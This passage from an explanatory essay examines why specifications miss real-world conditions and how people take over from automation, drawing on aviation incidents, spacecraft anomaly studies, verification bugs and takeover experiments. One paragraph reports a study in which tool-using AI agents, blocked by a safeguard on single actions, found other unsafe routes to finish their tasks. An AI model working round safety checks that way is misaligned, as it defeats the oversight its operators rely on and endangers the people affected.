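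One of the two specification bugs is disputed. IronFleet's code prevented the system from carrying out the same request twice, but its specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the protection by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known about the omission and that the property they were proving, as they understood it, did not include this protection. They added a comment to the code saying so. A customer charged twice for one purchase would probably call this a bug, but the proof could not show whose understanding was right.

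The distribution of the bugs is partly unsurprising, since the verified part had already passed its proofs. The more interesting result is that no protocol bugs were found in the verified systems. Fonseca and colleagues also sampled a year of bug reports from four unverified systems in real use and found twelve protocol bugs, with at least one in each system. They warn against comparing the totals, since the unverified systems are much larger and have many more features and users.

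Those twelve bugs were only about 2 percent of the 555 in the sample. Storage accounted for 230 and management tools for 160. So proving the protocol correct solves a hard problem, but most of the reported bugs in working systems were outside the protocol.

### When a machine writes the specification

Language models can now draft formal specifications from ordinary English, which saves skilled labour but adds another way to get the requirements wrong. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of how people specify, check and restrict the plans of AI agents, and calls specification the bottleneck. It reports that on one benchmark, only 24.8 to 34.2 percent of the models' translations into PDDL, a standard planning language, had the right meaning.

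The models usually produce well-formed PDDL, so the errors are mostly in its meaning. Suppose someone asks for the red block to go on the blue one, and the model writes a goal with the blue block on the red. A parser would find no error in the file. A planner will find a way to reach the goal, and a verifier can prove that the plan reaches it, but the blocks will end up the wrong way round. The blank fields that Moon and Varshney found in machine-written policies similarly passed their checks.

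A correct translation can also capture too little. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of agents that use software tools to carry out transactions. A safeguard blocked 94 percent of the unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. The safeguard covered only single actions, not the whole task that people cared about.

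These figures are weak evidence about specification in general. The translation result comes from a single benchmark, and the review includes work from as early as 2022, so it may understate what current models can do. Dantas and colleagues give seven of their nine main claims the lowest certainty grade, which means further studies are likely to produce substantially different numbers. The translation result does show that well-formed output is poor evidence of a correct specification, and that someone still has to compare the formal text with what people meant.

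### Fifteen of thirty-four incidents

*Out of control* (2003), a booklet from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), comes closest to answering this directly. Its analysis of incidents in which control systems failed dates from the first edition, in 1995. *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*, on the trade site FMLink, gives the breakdown for 34 incidents, which is enough to calculate the approximate number of cases in each category.

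| Stage at which the primary cause arose | Share | Incidents (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 44% | 15 |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% | 7 |
| Design and implementation | 15% | 5 |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% | 2 |

Specification is the largest group, at 44 percent of incidents, with three times as many as design and implementation. But the sample is so small that, even if it were random, the 95 percent confidence interval for that share would run from about 29 to 61 percent.

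The incidents in the booklet were not chosen at random. HSE published it to raise awareness of why control systems fail, so the cases are likely to be ones with a clear lesson. A collection of incidents also leaves out the occasions when an operator noticed a condition missing from the specification and dealt with it before any harm was done. This omission matters here because on those occasions people did what the argument from incompleteness expects of them.

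The 44 percent is a share of failures. Calculating a failure rate would require knowing how many control systems were running and for how long. Fifteen incidents would be alarming among a hundred systems, but much less so among a million. The share can also rise without anything getting worse. If better programming had prevented all five incidents in the design and implementation row, specification would have accounted for 15 of 29 incidents, or 52 percent.

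The category is also easy to stretch. In April 1999 a Titan rocket carrying a military satellite lost control because an incorrect constant in its software had reduced the measured roll rate to zero. One investigator could call that a data error, while another could say that the specification should have required a test that would catch a wrong constant, and put the failure in the top row of the table. Investigators could put almost any failure there, because they can nearly always describe a requirement that would have prevented it.

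### New requirements after launch

Spacecraft records avoid some of these problems because engineers report near misses and other surprises, not only accidents. *Operational Anomalies as a Cause of Safety-Critical Requirements Evolution*, by Lutz and Mikulski, uses a database in which operators file a report whenever a spacecraft behaves differently from what they expected. Such reports can reveal requirement gaps that a list of software defects would miss.

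The study covered the 189 most serious reports from seven spacecraft, including the Galileo mission to Jupiter and the Cassini mission to Saturn. Of these, 44 led engineers to change the software on board. Fifteen changes affected only the code, nine affected the design, and eleven added a new requirement. The other nine were maintenance fixes, unclassified reports and a few special cases.

Lutz and Mikulski were surprised that the earlier requirements had rarely been wrong. In all eleven cases, the requirements had left something out. Seven of the new requirements dealt with rare events. On one spacecraft, for instance, both redundant units failed and a message queue overflowed. On another, drifting debris interfered with the spacecraft's ability to work out its position. The other four new requirements made the software compensate for hardware, such as a damaged solar panel that would not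 open as planned.

Missing requirements account for a quarter of the changes to flight software, but only 6 percent of all the serious reports. Engineers resolved most of those reports by changing procedures, ground software or documents. Both figures are correct, so someone could make specifications look better or worse by choosing which one to cite.

The proportion also depends on whether one counts problems found before or after launch. In an earlier study by Lutz, most of the serious problems found while testing the Voyager and Galileo software involved requirements or interfaces. Lutz and Mikulski take the small number after launch as a sign that testing removes most such defects. That is plausible, but two of their seven spacecraft, Mars Climate Orbiter and Mars Polar Lander, were lost on arrival. The eleven cannot include whatever ended those two missions, because engineers could not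 upload a new requirement to a lost spacecraft.

### Unforeseeable, or only unwritten?

Mars Polar Lander probably crashed because its software concluded that it had landed when it had not, the opposite of the A320's mistake. Engineers knew that sensors in the lander's legs could give a brief false signal as the legs unfolded, but the software's requirements specification did not mention this, and the programmers did not allow for it. The software likely recorded the signal as a touchdown, then shut down the engines when it began to use that record 40 metres above the ground. The lander would have hit Mars at 22 metres per second.

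More often, the missing fact is common knowledge among some other group. Pilots know that planes routinely land on one set of wheels in a crosswind and that runways get wet, and network programmers know that messages can arrive twice. Such omissions fit the lesson HSE drew from its own cases, that people could have prevented obvious defects. According to FMLink, straightforward precautions would have been enough. If so, most of the HSE cases support doing more systematic analysis before the system starts running, and give little support to the idea that the world is too rich for any specification to capture.

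Still, investigators reach such judgements after they know which condition mattered. Before the accident, an analyst would have had to pick out a one-sided landing in heavy rain with an unexpected tailwind from a great many other combinations. A fair test of foreseeability would have analysts list the dangers before knowing the outcome, and would count how many harmless conditions they also listed. None of these studies did that. Fonseca and colleagues built a testing kit that detects 13 of their 16 bugs, but they designed it around the bugs they had already discovered, so the result doesn't show that ordinary testing would have found them.

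The omissions in the spacecraft study were harder to foresee. Lutz and Mikulski say the missing requirements involved subtle, rare or unexpected circumstances, and finding them in advance would have been difficult and expensive. They recommend more thorough analysis of hazards and failures, which they think is worth the cost for systems this critical, but they see no easy way for it to prevent such changes altogether.

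When somebody already knows about an omission, writing it down is usually better than relying on an operator to notice it later. People are more clearly needed for the omissions that remain after a thorough search, and the spacecraft engineers had a large advantage over the crew at Warsaw in dealing with these. In six of the incidents that led to new requirements, the spacecraft's fault protection had already responded, for example by entering a safe mode, so the engineers could investigate from the ground and write the missing requirement. The A320 had no safe mode to enter at 170 knots on a wet runway, and for nine seconds none of the controls its pilots tried slowed it down.

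## What can a person contribute when conditions fall outside the model?

The pilots at Warsaw could tell that their aircraft was on the runway, while its computers relied on only a few sensor readings. People often have this advantage over machines because nobody has to decide in advance which facts they can use.

In the walk-in oven example, the technician has pulled the door shut behind him, and a colleague walking past sees his toolbox on the floor outside. The controller has no input that could detect it. She also notices that the toolbox conflicts with the closed door, since it suggests that he hasn't finished, so she stops assuming that a closed door means an empty oven. She cuts the power to the whole building, which ruins the batches in two other ovens, because she now cares more about finding him than about production.

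She used information that the system could not receive, noticed a conflict, and changed her description of the problem and then the goal. Engineers could have programmed a machine to do any of this if they had thought of toolboxes, but she could do it without that preparation because she knows a good deal about technicians and tools that has nothing to do with ovens. Her contribution also depended on her happening to walk past.

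### Skills, rules and knowledge

How well people do this depends on the kind of thinking the situation requires. Rasmussen (1983), in *Skills, rules, and knowledge; signals, signs, and symbols*, distinguished three levels of human performance. Skill-based behaviour, such as keeping an aircraft's wings level, is practised and needs little conscious thought. In rule-based behaviour, a person recognises a familiar situation and applies a stored procedure, as when a fire light comes on and the pilot starts the engine-fire checklist. Knowledge-based behaviour is needed when no stored procedure fits. The person has to use their understanding of the system to work out what is happening, choose a goal and think through what each possible action would do.

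Jens Rasmussen, who studied how technicians trace faults in circuits, divided information into signals, signs and symbols, as the Surfing Complexity blog post *From Rasmussen to Moylan* (2026) explains. One fuel gauge can supply all three. A pilot moving fuel between tanks watches the reading as a signal and stops when it reaches the right level. If the reading passes a limit, it is a sign to start the fuel-imbalance checklist. The reading is a symbol when the pilot reasons from it, for example by asking why one tank is emptying faster than the other and considering whether the tank has a hole.

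Operators usually need knowledge-based behaviour to handle an unanticipated condition, because procedure writers tend to share the designers' assumptions. But operators also have rules of their own, and a crew may be familiar with a condition missing from the designers' model, such as the one-sided landing at Warsaw. They can then respond quickly by applying a rule.

People are less reliable in the harder cases, where the conditions are new to them too. Johnson's lecture slide *Rasmussen* lists typical errors at each level. People working by rules may misclassify the situation and apply the wrong rule, especially when a new condition looks like an old one. If they realise the condition is new, they have to reason with incomplete or incorrect knowledge, often under a heavy workload.

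In *Ecological Interface Design*, Vicente and Rasmussen argue that an interface should support all three levels of cognitive control without forcing people to work at a higher level than the task demands. On a flight deck, this supports writing a checklist for every failure the designers can foresee, which leaves pilots more attention for the failures they cannot.

### Fifty minutes over Singapore

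On 4 November 2010, Qantas flight 32, an Airbus A380, left Singapore for Sydney with 469 people on board. As it climbed through 7,000 feet, a turbine disc in its number 2 engine broke apart. *Uncontained Failure* (Lacagnina, 2013) reports that pieces went through the wing, ripped open a fuel tank and cut large bundles of wiring. Designers plan for the loss of one of an A380's four engines, but the cut wiring also caused systems with no obvious connection to the engine to fail at the same time.

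Centre for Aviation's *ATSB* recounts that the crew heard two loud bangs, almost together, and then saw indications that the engine had failed. The captain levelled off and expected the automatic thrust control to hold the speed. When it did not, he pulled the thrust levers back himself. A long stream of alerts followed. One of the pilots went into the cabin to look at the damage, and an off-duty Qantas pilot among the passengers showed him the tail camera's picture on a seat-back screen, with fluid streaming from the left wing. From the lower deck he could see that the fluid was fuel and that the wing had holes in it, which no sensor measured.

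The crew needed time for comprehension. The aircraft was controllable and had plenty of fuel, so they circled near the airport while they worked through the alerts and procedures, which took about 50 minutes. Most of this work was rule-based, but some alerts concerned a fuel imbalance, for which the usual response was to transfer fuel between tanks. The crew chose not to, because they did not know whether the tanks and pipes were intact. In Rasmussen's terms, they treated these alerts as symbols, which gave evidence about the state of the wing, rather than as signs to be answered with a rule. After finishing the procedures, they went through the systems again to establish what each could still do.

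The crew's projection was mostly about the landing. The aircraft was far above its normal landing weight, with damaged brakes and flight controls. When the crew entered the failures into the program that calculates landing distance, it gave no valid answer. They knew that the runway was dry, so they removed the entries for a wet one, and the program then calculated that they could stop with 100 metres to spare. They warned the cabin crew that the aircraft might run off the end. They also checked how the aircraft handled at low speed, with the flaps and wheels down, while they were still high enough to recover if something went wrong. The aircraft stopped about 150 metres from the end of the runway, and nobody was hurt.

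The ATSB's *In-flight uncontained engine failure Airbus A380-842, VH-OQA, overhead Batam Island, Indonesia* (2013), the summary of the official Australian investigation, credits the crew with managing the situation and completing the required actions for a "multitude of system failures". The flight is good evidence that people can handle a condition that the procedures did not cover as a whole. But this crew had help that most would lack, with five pilots in the cockpit, two of them there only because the captain was having a routine check. Circling for 50 minutes was reasonable given what the crew knew, but nobody on board knew of one fact that mattered to that decision. Investigators later found signs of a brief flash fire inside a fuel tank in the left wing.

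### One flight in five

Famous rescues are a poor guide to what pilots do on an average day. The *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013), by a joint working group of American regulators, airlines, manufacturers and researchers, is the largest attempt to find out. It drew on 9,155 flights worldwide on which trained observers recorded the threats and errors that crews met and how they dealt with them. The group also read the official reports on 26 accidents and 20 major incidents.

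| Flights | Number | Share in which a malfunction was a threat or factor |
|---|---|---|
| Normal flights with an observer | 9,155 | 20% |
| Major incidents | 20 | over 50% |
| Accidents | 26 | 15% |

Flight plans are also incomplete in more ordinary ways. Only one flight in ten finished as the crew had originally entered it in the flight computer. Almost 60 percent met bad weather, although that count includes both mild turbulence and thunderstorms.

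In the table, malfunctions are common in the incidents that ended safely and rare in the accidents. This comparison cannot show how often crews succeed, because an event counts as an incident rather than an accident partly because the crew succeeded. The group also chose only events relevant to its own subject, and warned that its percentages do not show how often anything occurs in accidents as a whole.

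ALPA's *The Important Data You Don’t See* (2024), an article from the American pilots' union, goes further. It combines the 20 percent with a rate of one accident per 629,000 successful jet flights, and concludes that pilots intervened to keep flights safe more than 157,000 times for every accident to which human error contributed. The article's figure matches this calculation, if human error contributes to 80 percent of accidents:

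$$\frac{629{,}000 \times 0.20}{0.80} = 157{,}250.$$

Nobody counted those interventions. The calculation assumes that every malfunction needed a pilot to keep the flight safe, but many malfunctions are minor, and an automatic system could have handled others. Counting averted accidents would require estimating what would have happened without the pilots. *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Hydraulic Systems Failure*, which covers a joint simulator experiment by NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration, acknowledges that there is "little or no quantitative data" on how many accidents crews avert.

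The 20 percent figure has a bigger weakness as evidence about unanticipated conditions. The working group says that most ways aircraft parts fail are well understood and are handled by redundant equipment or written procedures. So the observers were mostly watching rule-based behaviour in conditions that somebody had anticipated. The group classed a failure as "unanticipated by designers" if it had no checklist or defined procedure. It says that cases with no checklist, or with several failures and overlapping checklists, are rare. Its examples include Qantas 32 and a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 in 2005, whose software accepted readings from an accelerometer already known to be faulty. The crew's manuals had no specific instructions for the upset that followed.

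Airlines and manufacturers told the group that failures without a procedure may be becoming more common, because modern cockpit systems are so closely connected that nobody can test every combination. That is an opinion from interviews, but it fits what happened to the A380.

Pilots also create some of the problems they solve. Crews caught and corrected 52 percent of their errors in using the automation before those errors were linked to a further error or an undesired state of the aircraft, such as a wrong altitude. Another 37 percent were linked to one of these outcomes.

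NASA researchers tried to find out how crews adapt, as well as how often things break. In *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019) repeated the working group's 20 percent figure without measuring it again. They interviewed 21 airline pilots between flights and asked each to describe an unplanned or unexpected event from routine work, but did not ask how often such events occurred.

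Much of what the pilots described involved information that no flight computer was using. They listened to other crews on the shared radio frequency, noticed from a voice that someone was inexperienced or under stress, and felt when the controls responded oddly. They also chose another runway or airport in advance and decided what would make them switch to it. One crew that hit a bird used the radio to warn the aircraft behind. The pilots thought of all this as part of the job, which the researchers suspect is why so little of it gets reported.

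Holder (2025) reached a similar view in *The "Good" Pilot* by watching crews at airlines on several continents. She describes a pilot's central task as managing the complexity of the operation, mostly by non-technical means.

Holbrook and colleagues also cite an analysis of more than 10 million flights into 32 American airports, which found that only 12.4 percent kept fully to the height and course of the published arrival route. The deviations could be sensible adaptations to storms and traffic, or they could be careless. The researchers can't tell which from the tracks alone, so they also want to ask pilots for their reasons.

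### Stopping the simulator

After a safe landing, it is easy to say that the crew "understood the situation." To measure awareness independently of the result, researchers often use the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley developed in the 1980s. While a pilot flies a simulator, the experimenter freezes it at an unpredictable moment and blanks the screens. The pilot then answers questions about perception, comprehension and projection, such as "How much fuel is in the left tank?", "Is it leaking?" and "Will you reach the other airport?" The experimenter compares the answers with the simulator's record, allowing a margin for numbers, and restarts the flight. A pilot who is right about the leak in 14 of 20 freezes scores 70 percent on that question.

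SAGAT questions pilots during the simulation, so it doesn't rely on what they remember afterwards, when they know how the flight ended. It still tests memory, because the screens are blank during the questions, and a pilot who had forgotten the fuel figure but knew exactly where to look would score badly. A more important limit here is that even when a staged failure surprises the pilot, somebody had to think of it, program it and write a question about it. SAGAT can therefore show how well people notice conditions that an experimenter listed, but it provides less evidence about how well they notice conditions that nobody listed.

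The safety researchers Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argued in *Human factors and folk models* (2004) that terms like "situation awareness" are everyday labels that people mistake for scientific explanations. Dekker returned to the subject in *The danger of losing situation awareness* (2015), citing an earlier warning by John Flach that such explanations are circular. People say a pilot made a mistake because he had lost situation awareness, then cite the mistake as evidence that he had lost it.

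The objection is strong when applied to accident statistics. The working group found reduced awareness to be a factor in over half of the accidents it reviewed, but it relied on official reports by investigators who knew that each flight had ended in an accident. Some of the crews may have been at least as aware as crews who landed safely.

Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in 2008 that many experiments support the concept of situation awareness and that researchers can measure it separately from performance. When an experimenter pauses a simulation to ask questions, a pilot can answer them all correctly and then fly badly, or answer badly and still fly safely. Recording the answers first lets the experimenter test whether poor awareness leads to errors, so the explanation is no longer circular. This reply seems right about experiments, but the explanations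 in accident reports remain circular because nobody measured awareness before the accident.

Dekker also objects that defining awareness as whatever the test measures reduces the concept almost to mathematics, which has to be consistent with itself but does not have to represent anything in the world. Smith made much the same complaint about proofs. A SAGAT score shows that a pilot's answers agree with a simulator, and a person still has to judge whether the simulator and the questions include what matters in flight.

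*Broken components versus broken systems*, a response to Dekker, offers another solution by attributing loss of awareness to systems rather than individuals. This fits Qantas 32 fairly well. News of the fuel leak passed from a camera to a passenger, then to one pilot and then to the rest, so testing any one person's memory would have been the wrong way to measure awareness of the leak. The idea is less helpful to a designer who has to decide what a lone operator at a desk must know.

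The three levels are still useful for describing what a crew did if the evidence comes from before the outcome. The Qantas crew refused to transfer fuel and recalculated the landing in flight, so identifying those decisions does not depend on hindsight, but it also does not prove that they saved the aircraft.

### The improvisations that failed

People also have incomplete models, and sometimes the missing part is the automation itself. On Lion Air flight 610 in 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in 2019, a faulty sensor reading led software on the Boeing 737 MAX to push the nose down repeatedly. All 346 people on the two flights died. Boeing had left the software out of the manual that the Lion Air pilots used. Whether this gap in the model led to deaths depended partly on who was in the cockpit. On the evening before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had the same fault in the same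 aircraft. With a third pilot in the cockpit, they switched off the electric motor that was moving the tail surface and flew on to Jakarta.

Chandra, Sparko and Kendra (2023), in *Flightcrew Response to Aircraft System Failures*, compared both crashes with three flights whose crews coped better, including Qantas 32. They concluded that experienced crews made well-reasoned and well-timed decisions, and that time pressure and high workload may make responses worse. They also reviewed 20 reports from pilots and noted that it is hard to decide when to stop diagnosing a fault and start planning to land elsewhere. But Federal Aviation Administration officials had picked the five accidents as pertinent examples, and everyone knew the outcomes. Chandra and colleagues call their insights "somewhat speculative".

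Selection bias is a problem for the whole literature on rescues. Holbrook and colleagues retell the story of Abraham Wald, who studied the bullet holes in bombers that returned from missions in the Second World War. He advised putting armour where there were no holes, because aircraft hit in those places had not come back. They use the story to argue that safety research neglects flights that go well, but it applies equally to famous rescues. People write books about crews who improvise and survive, while a fatal attempt may be recorded as pilot error, and the reasoning behind it is often lost with the crew. Holbrook and colleagues also warn against judging an action by its result. Rejecting a takeoff, for instance, is safer in some circumstances and more dangerous in others.

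A person who understands the situation also needs time and the means to act. In January 2009, birds disabled both engines of US Airways flight 1549 soon after takeoff from New York. The captain gave up on reaching an airport and landed on the Hudson River, which the official investigators judged the choice most likely to let people survive. The aircraft's automatic protection against flying too slowly worked throughout and helped him.

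A year earlier, both engines of a British Airways 777 had lost power on the final approach to Heathrow. According to the official report, which the working group quotes, the failure was unprecedented. The pilots had about a minute and could not restore power. They kept the wings level, and the aircraft hit the ground short of the runway, but everyone survived. The Qantas crew could spend 50 minutes on checklists only because their aircraft could still fly and had enough fuel to circle.

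## Why are people often unready to take over, and how long do they need?

The Qantas crew had five pilots and 50 minutes, but someone who takes over from automation may be alone and have only a few seconds, after months of mostly watching. The psychologist Bainbridge (1983) explained why this is a bad arrangement in *Ironies of Automation*, a short paper that most later research on the subject starts from.

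Designers often automate a job because they think operators are unreliable, but they leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. These tasks are an arbitrary collection, and designers may give little thought to helping anyone do them. The tasks usually include checking that the automation is working, and taking over or calling someone more experienced when it is not.

Monitoring an automated system and taking over from it both require knowledge that people mostly get by doing the work themselves. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who takes over because of an alarm has to make the first decisions without that preparation. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates her argument that unskilled supervisors would not know what they were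 looking for. If designers chose a computer because it can weigh more factors than a person, or weigh them faster, nobody can check its decisions as it makes them.

Bainbridge also warned that early automated plants could give a misleading impression of safety, because the people monitoring them had previously run them by hand and their successors would not have that experience. She concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs anyone to step in, may require the greatest investment in training.

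### Attention, trust, feedback and skill

People who watch automation instead of doing the task can lose awareness and skill, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. It has several causes, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

One cause is that attention fades. Bainbridge cites studies showing that even highly motivated people start to miss things after about half an hour of watching a display on which very little happens. *Cognitive effects of prolonged continuous human-machine interaction* (Hinss, Brock and Roy, 2022) describes a later experiment in which people's voluntary attention declined over 35 minutes, while their involuntary response to a sudden stimulus did not. An alarm may therefore still get a tired operator's attention. But an unanticipated condition often has no alarm, because nobody thought to program one, so the operator has to look for the problem.

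Hinss and colleagues also report a study of professional train drivers on simulated eight-hour shifts. Moderately tired drivers did more than necessary, such as braking too much, while extremely tired drivers more often failed to act at all.

Even someone who is wide awake can misplace their trust in automation. Trust is calibrated when it matches how trustworthy the system is. Hinss and colleagues mention a Panamanian passenger ship whose crew relied on automatic navigation for a day until the ship ran aground, at a cost of more than $7 million. In the early 1990s, Raja Parasuraman and colleagues found that people noticed fewer failures when the automation's reliability had been constant than when it had varied.

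This inattention is partly reasonable. Suppose, for illustration, that a system needs help once every 4,000 hours on average, and its operator works 1,600 hours a year. The operator will be needed about once every two and a half years. Looking away for a minute will almost always do no harm, so telling people to stay alert is unlikely to be enough.

Poor feedback can leave even an attentive and suitably sceptical person unaware of what the machine is doing. Norman (1990), in *The "problem" of automation*, attributes many of the difficulties with automation to poor feedback rather than to too much automation. He compares an autopilot with a human first officer. If the aircraft kept pulling to one side, the first officer would mention having to hold more and more correction. An autopilot may apply the same correction without any indication until it reaches its limit. The pilot then has to take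 over an aircraft that is badly out of balance and work out why.

Finally, skills deteriorate when people do not use them. The aviation blog Inner Airmanship's *Isn't it ironic, don't you think* (2018) quotes Bainbridge making this point about physical skills. For airline pilots, the loss of mental skills may matter more. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' hand-flying and instrument scanning were mostly intact, even among those who said they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising failed instruments. A pilot would need these skills to understand an unfamiliar situation.

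### What happens when the automation stops

In *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested part of this account. They gave people a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that recommends decisions using stored rules. They varied how much of the deciding the program did, then made it fail. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. People who kept more control lost less awareness. Endsley and Kiris attributed the loss of awareness mainly to people processing information passively instead of working out the decision themselves.

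Later researchers compared systems by their degree of automation, meaning how much of the sensing, analysis, decision and action the machine performs, and how independently. A program that highlights two aircraft on converging paths has a lower degree than one that also chooses a new altitude for one of them and sends it there. The "lumberjack effect", named after the idea that taller trees fall harder, is the prediction that a higher degree of automation will improve performance while the automation works and worsen it when the automation fails.

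The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. The original papers often omitted effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment and calculated Kendall's tau. Tau is +1 if the result always rises as automation increases, −1 if it always falls, and near zero if there is no consistent relation.

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
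| Performance after people return to manual work | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The averages fit the prediction, but the individual experiments vary. In five of the nine that measured the return to manual work, more automation made it worse. Three showed practically no relation, and one showed an improvement. The statistical tests also covered only effects in the predicted direction. Testing for effects in either direction would double the p-values, to about 0.06 for the return to manual work and 0.10 for awareness, both above the usual threshold of 0.05.

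The meta-analysis is best known for locating a boundary between automation that helps people analyse a situation and automation that helps them choose an action. Six experiments compared the two. Across this boundary, the tau for returning to manual work was −0.90, which suggests that people stay readier to take over if they keep choosing the actions themselves. But only two of the six experiments measured that return, and both came from a research group that included two of the meta-analysis's authors. The boundary is plausible, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the meta-analysis's total of 18 experiments suggests.

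*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) later tested a similar contrast in a larger experiment, with 204 students trained in simulated air traffic control. For half of them, a system highlighted every pair of aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the students judged which pairs would come too close. For the other half, a different system resolved these conflicts itself. Over three half-hour scenarios, each system dealt with 24 conflicts and missed the same six without warning.

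The students with the more automated system took 12.1 seconds longer, on average, to resolve the conflicts it had missed, but they did not resolve significantly fewer. In that time, an aircraft flying at 510 knots covers about 3.2 kilometres, or a third of the minimum separation that the students had to maintain. The delay is long enough to matter, but whether it causes an accident depends on how early the operator notices the problem.

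### Licensed operators in a reactor simulator

Students acted as the operators in 14 of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) instead studied licensed nuclear crews, who carried out realistic procedures with different degrees of automation in a simulator of a full control room. Their awareness rose as automation increased, contrary to the prediction, and the expected effects on workload and on performance after a failure did not appear.

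Three of the researchers behind the meta-analysis joined a reply to this study, *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. In it, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues point out that the automation in the nuclear experiment did not fail. The fault was in a valve, and the automation, a computerised system that helped crews follow test procedures for the plant's pressure relief equipment, kept working. Better assistance with a fault might well improve a crew's response to it.

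They also question how the experiment measured awareness. Operators had to say which plant readings were important, whereas a technique such as SAGAT tests whether they know the current readings. Someone can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Only eight crews worked in each arrangement of the conditions, so the experiment could have missed a real effect. The operators' own ratings suggested that more automation left them further out of the loop. Wickens and colleagues conclude that nobody yet knows how far the lumberjack effect applies to complex work.

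These criticisms weaken the nuclear result, but they do not show that the student experiments predict what happens in control rooms. In an earlier exchange with another researcher, Jamieson and Skraaning argued that simple and complex systems differ in kind, so findings from one may not predict performance in the other. There are also more specific reasons to expect different results, though not all in the same direction.

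Professionals have knowledge that a student cannot learn in an hour, and they can use it to reconstruct what is happening after a period of inattention. They also work in crews, with procedures and alarms. These advantages would make them readier to take over than the experiments suggest. But the students in the air traffic experiment had good reason to keep checking, because they met a failure about once every 15 minutes, and an operator whose system has worked for years has no such reason. Short experiments also can't measure the decay of skill that Bainbridge described, because people who learned a task that morning have no long-practised skill to lose.

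The two kinds of test also leave out a common form of unanticipated condition. At Warsaw the computers kept applying a rule to a situation it did not fit, so they neither broke down nor helped. To test how people respond to this, an experimenter would have to give professionals automation that works for months and then does the wrong thing without indicating a fault.

### Ninety metres before any correction

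Researchers have timed many more takeovers in cars than in control rooms. In 2019, Bo Zhang and four colleagues combined 129 studies, most of them in driving simulators. Takeover time was the interval from the warning, or from the start of the event if there was none, to the driver's first intervention. The average was about 2.7 seconds, but averages for particular test conditions ranged from under one second to almost 20. Drivers were slower when holding a device or looking at another task. They were faster when they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment, and when the situation was more urgent.

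Because people take over faster when the situation is urgent, the average takeover time partly reflects how much time the experimenters allowed. When Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers to resume control with no emergency, individual times ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds. Some of them could surely have acted sooner, but drivers with time to look around may use it to understand the road before touching the controls.

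Takeover time is also measured only up to the driver's first action, which may not be the right one. In a 2014 simulator study, Natasha Merat and colleagues found that drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again.

Consider a car travelling at 30 metres per second, or 108 kilometres an hour. A driver who takes three seconds to respond uses up 90 metres before making any correction. If the car then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, the total stopping distance is

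$$30 \times 3 + \frac{30^2}{2 \times 7} \approx 90 + 64 = 154 \text{ metres}.$$

Suppose a stationary lorry comes into view 120 metres ahead. A driver who responds in 1.5 seconds stops with 11 metres to spare. A driver who takes three seconds has only 30 metres left for braking and hits the lorry at about 22 metres per second (79 kilometres an hour). Any design that relies on a person taking over includes an assumption about how quickly they will respond, as the Boeing 737 MAX's did, and the average response time is a poor choice because many people are slower.

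Looking away from the road is dangerous, and it contributed to the death of a pedestrian hit by an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. It is less clear how much automation itself makes drivers look away. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) is a meta-analysis prompted by conflicting results in earlier studies. Some had found that drivers glanced away from the road much more often when using partial automation, and others had not. The results also conflicted on whether partial automation left drivers with an unsuitable mental workload or with about the same workload as ordinary driving.

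Drivers can keep their eyes on the road and still be unready to take over. Trent Victor and colleagues (2018) ran three test-track experiments in which 106 drivers supervised a highly reliable automated car. After 30 minutes, the car in front moved out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a rubbish bag that the automation did not avoid. Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and some drivers had explicit instructions about the system's limits and their own responsibility. Still, 21 of 76 drivers (28 percent) crashed while looking at the obstacle.

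Victor and colleagues concluded that these drivers had expected the car to handle the obstacle. In Endsley's terms, they perceived the obstacle but wrongly projected what would happen next. The researchers could make drivers watch the road and hold the wheel, but had no comparable way to make them understand that they needed to act.

The exact percentage matters less than the finding that such crashes happen. With 76 drivers, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 19 to 39 percent. The test may overstate the risk, because a driver might knowingly run over a rubbish bag or assume that researchers would not let a test become dangerous. It may also understate the risk, because half an hour is a short time to get used to automation, and people who have used it safely for a year may expect even more of it.

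### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and at 2:10:05 UTC the autopilot disconnected because its speed readings no longer agreed. The automatic thrust control disconnected soon afterwards, and the flight controls changed to a mode without the usual protection against stalling.

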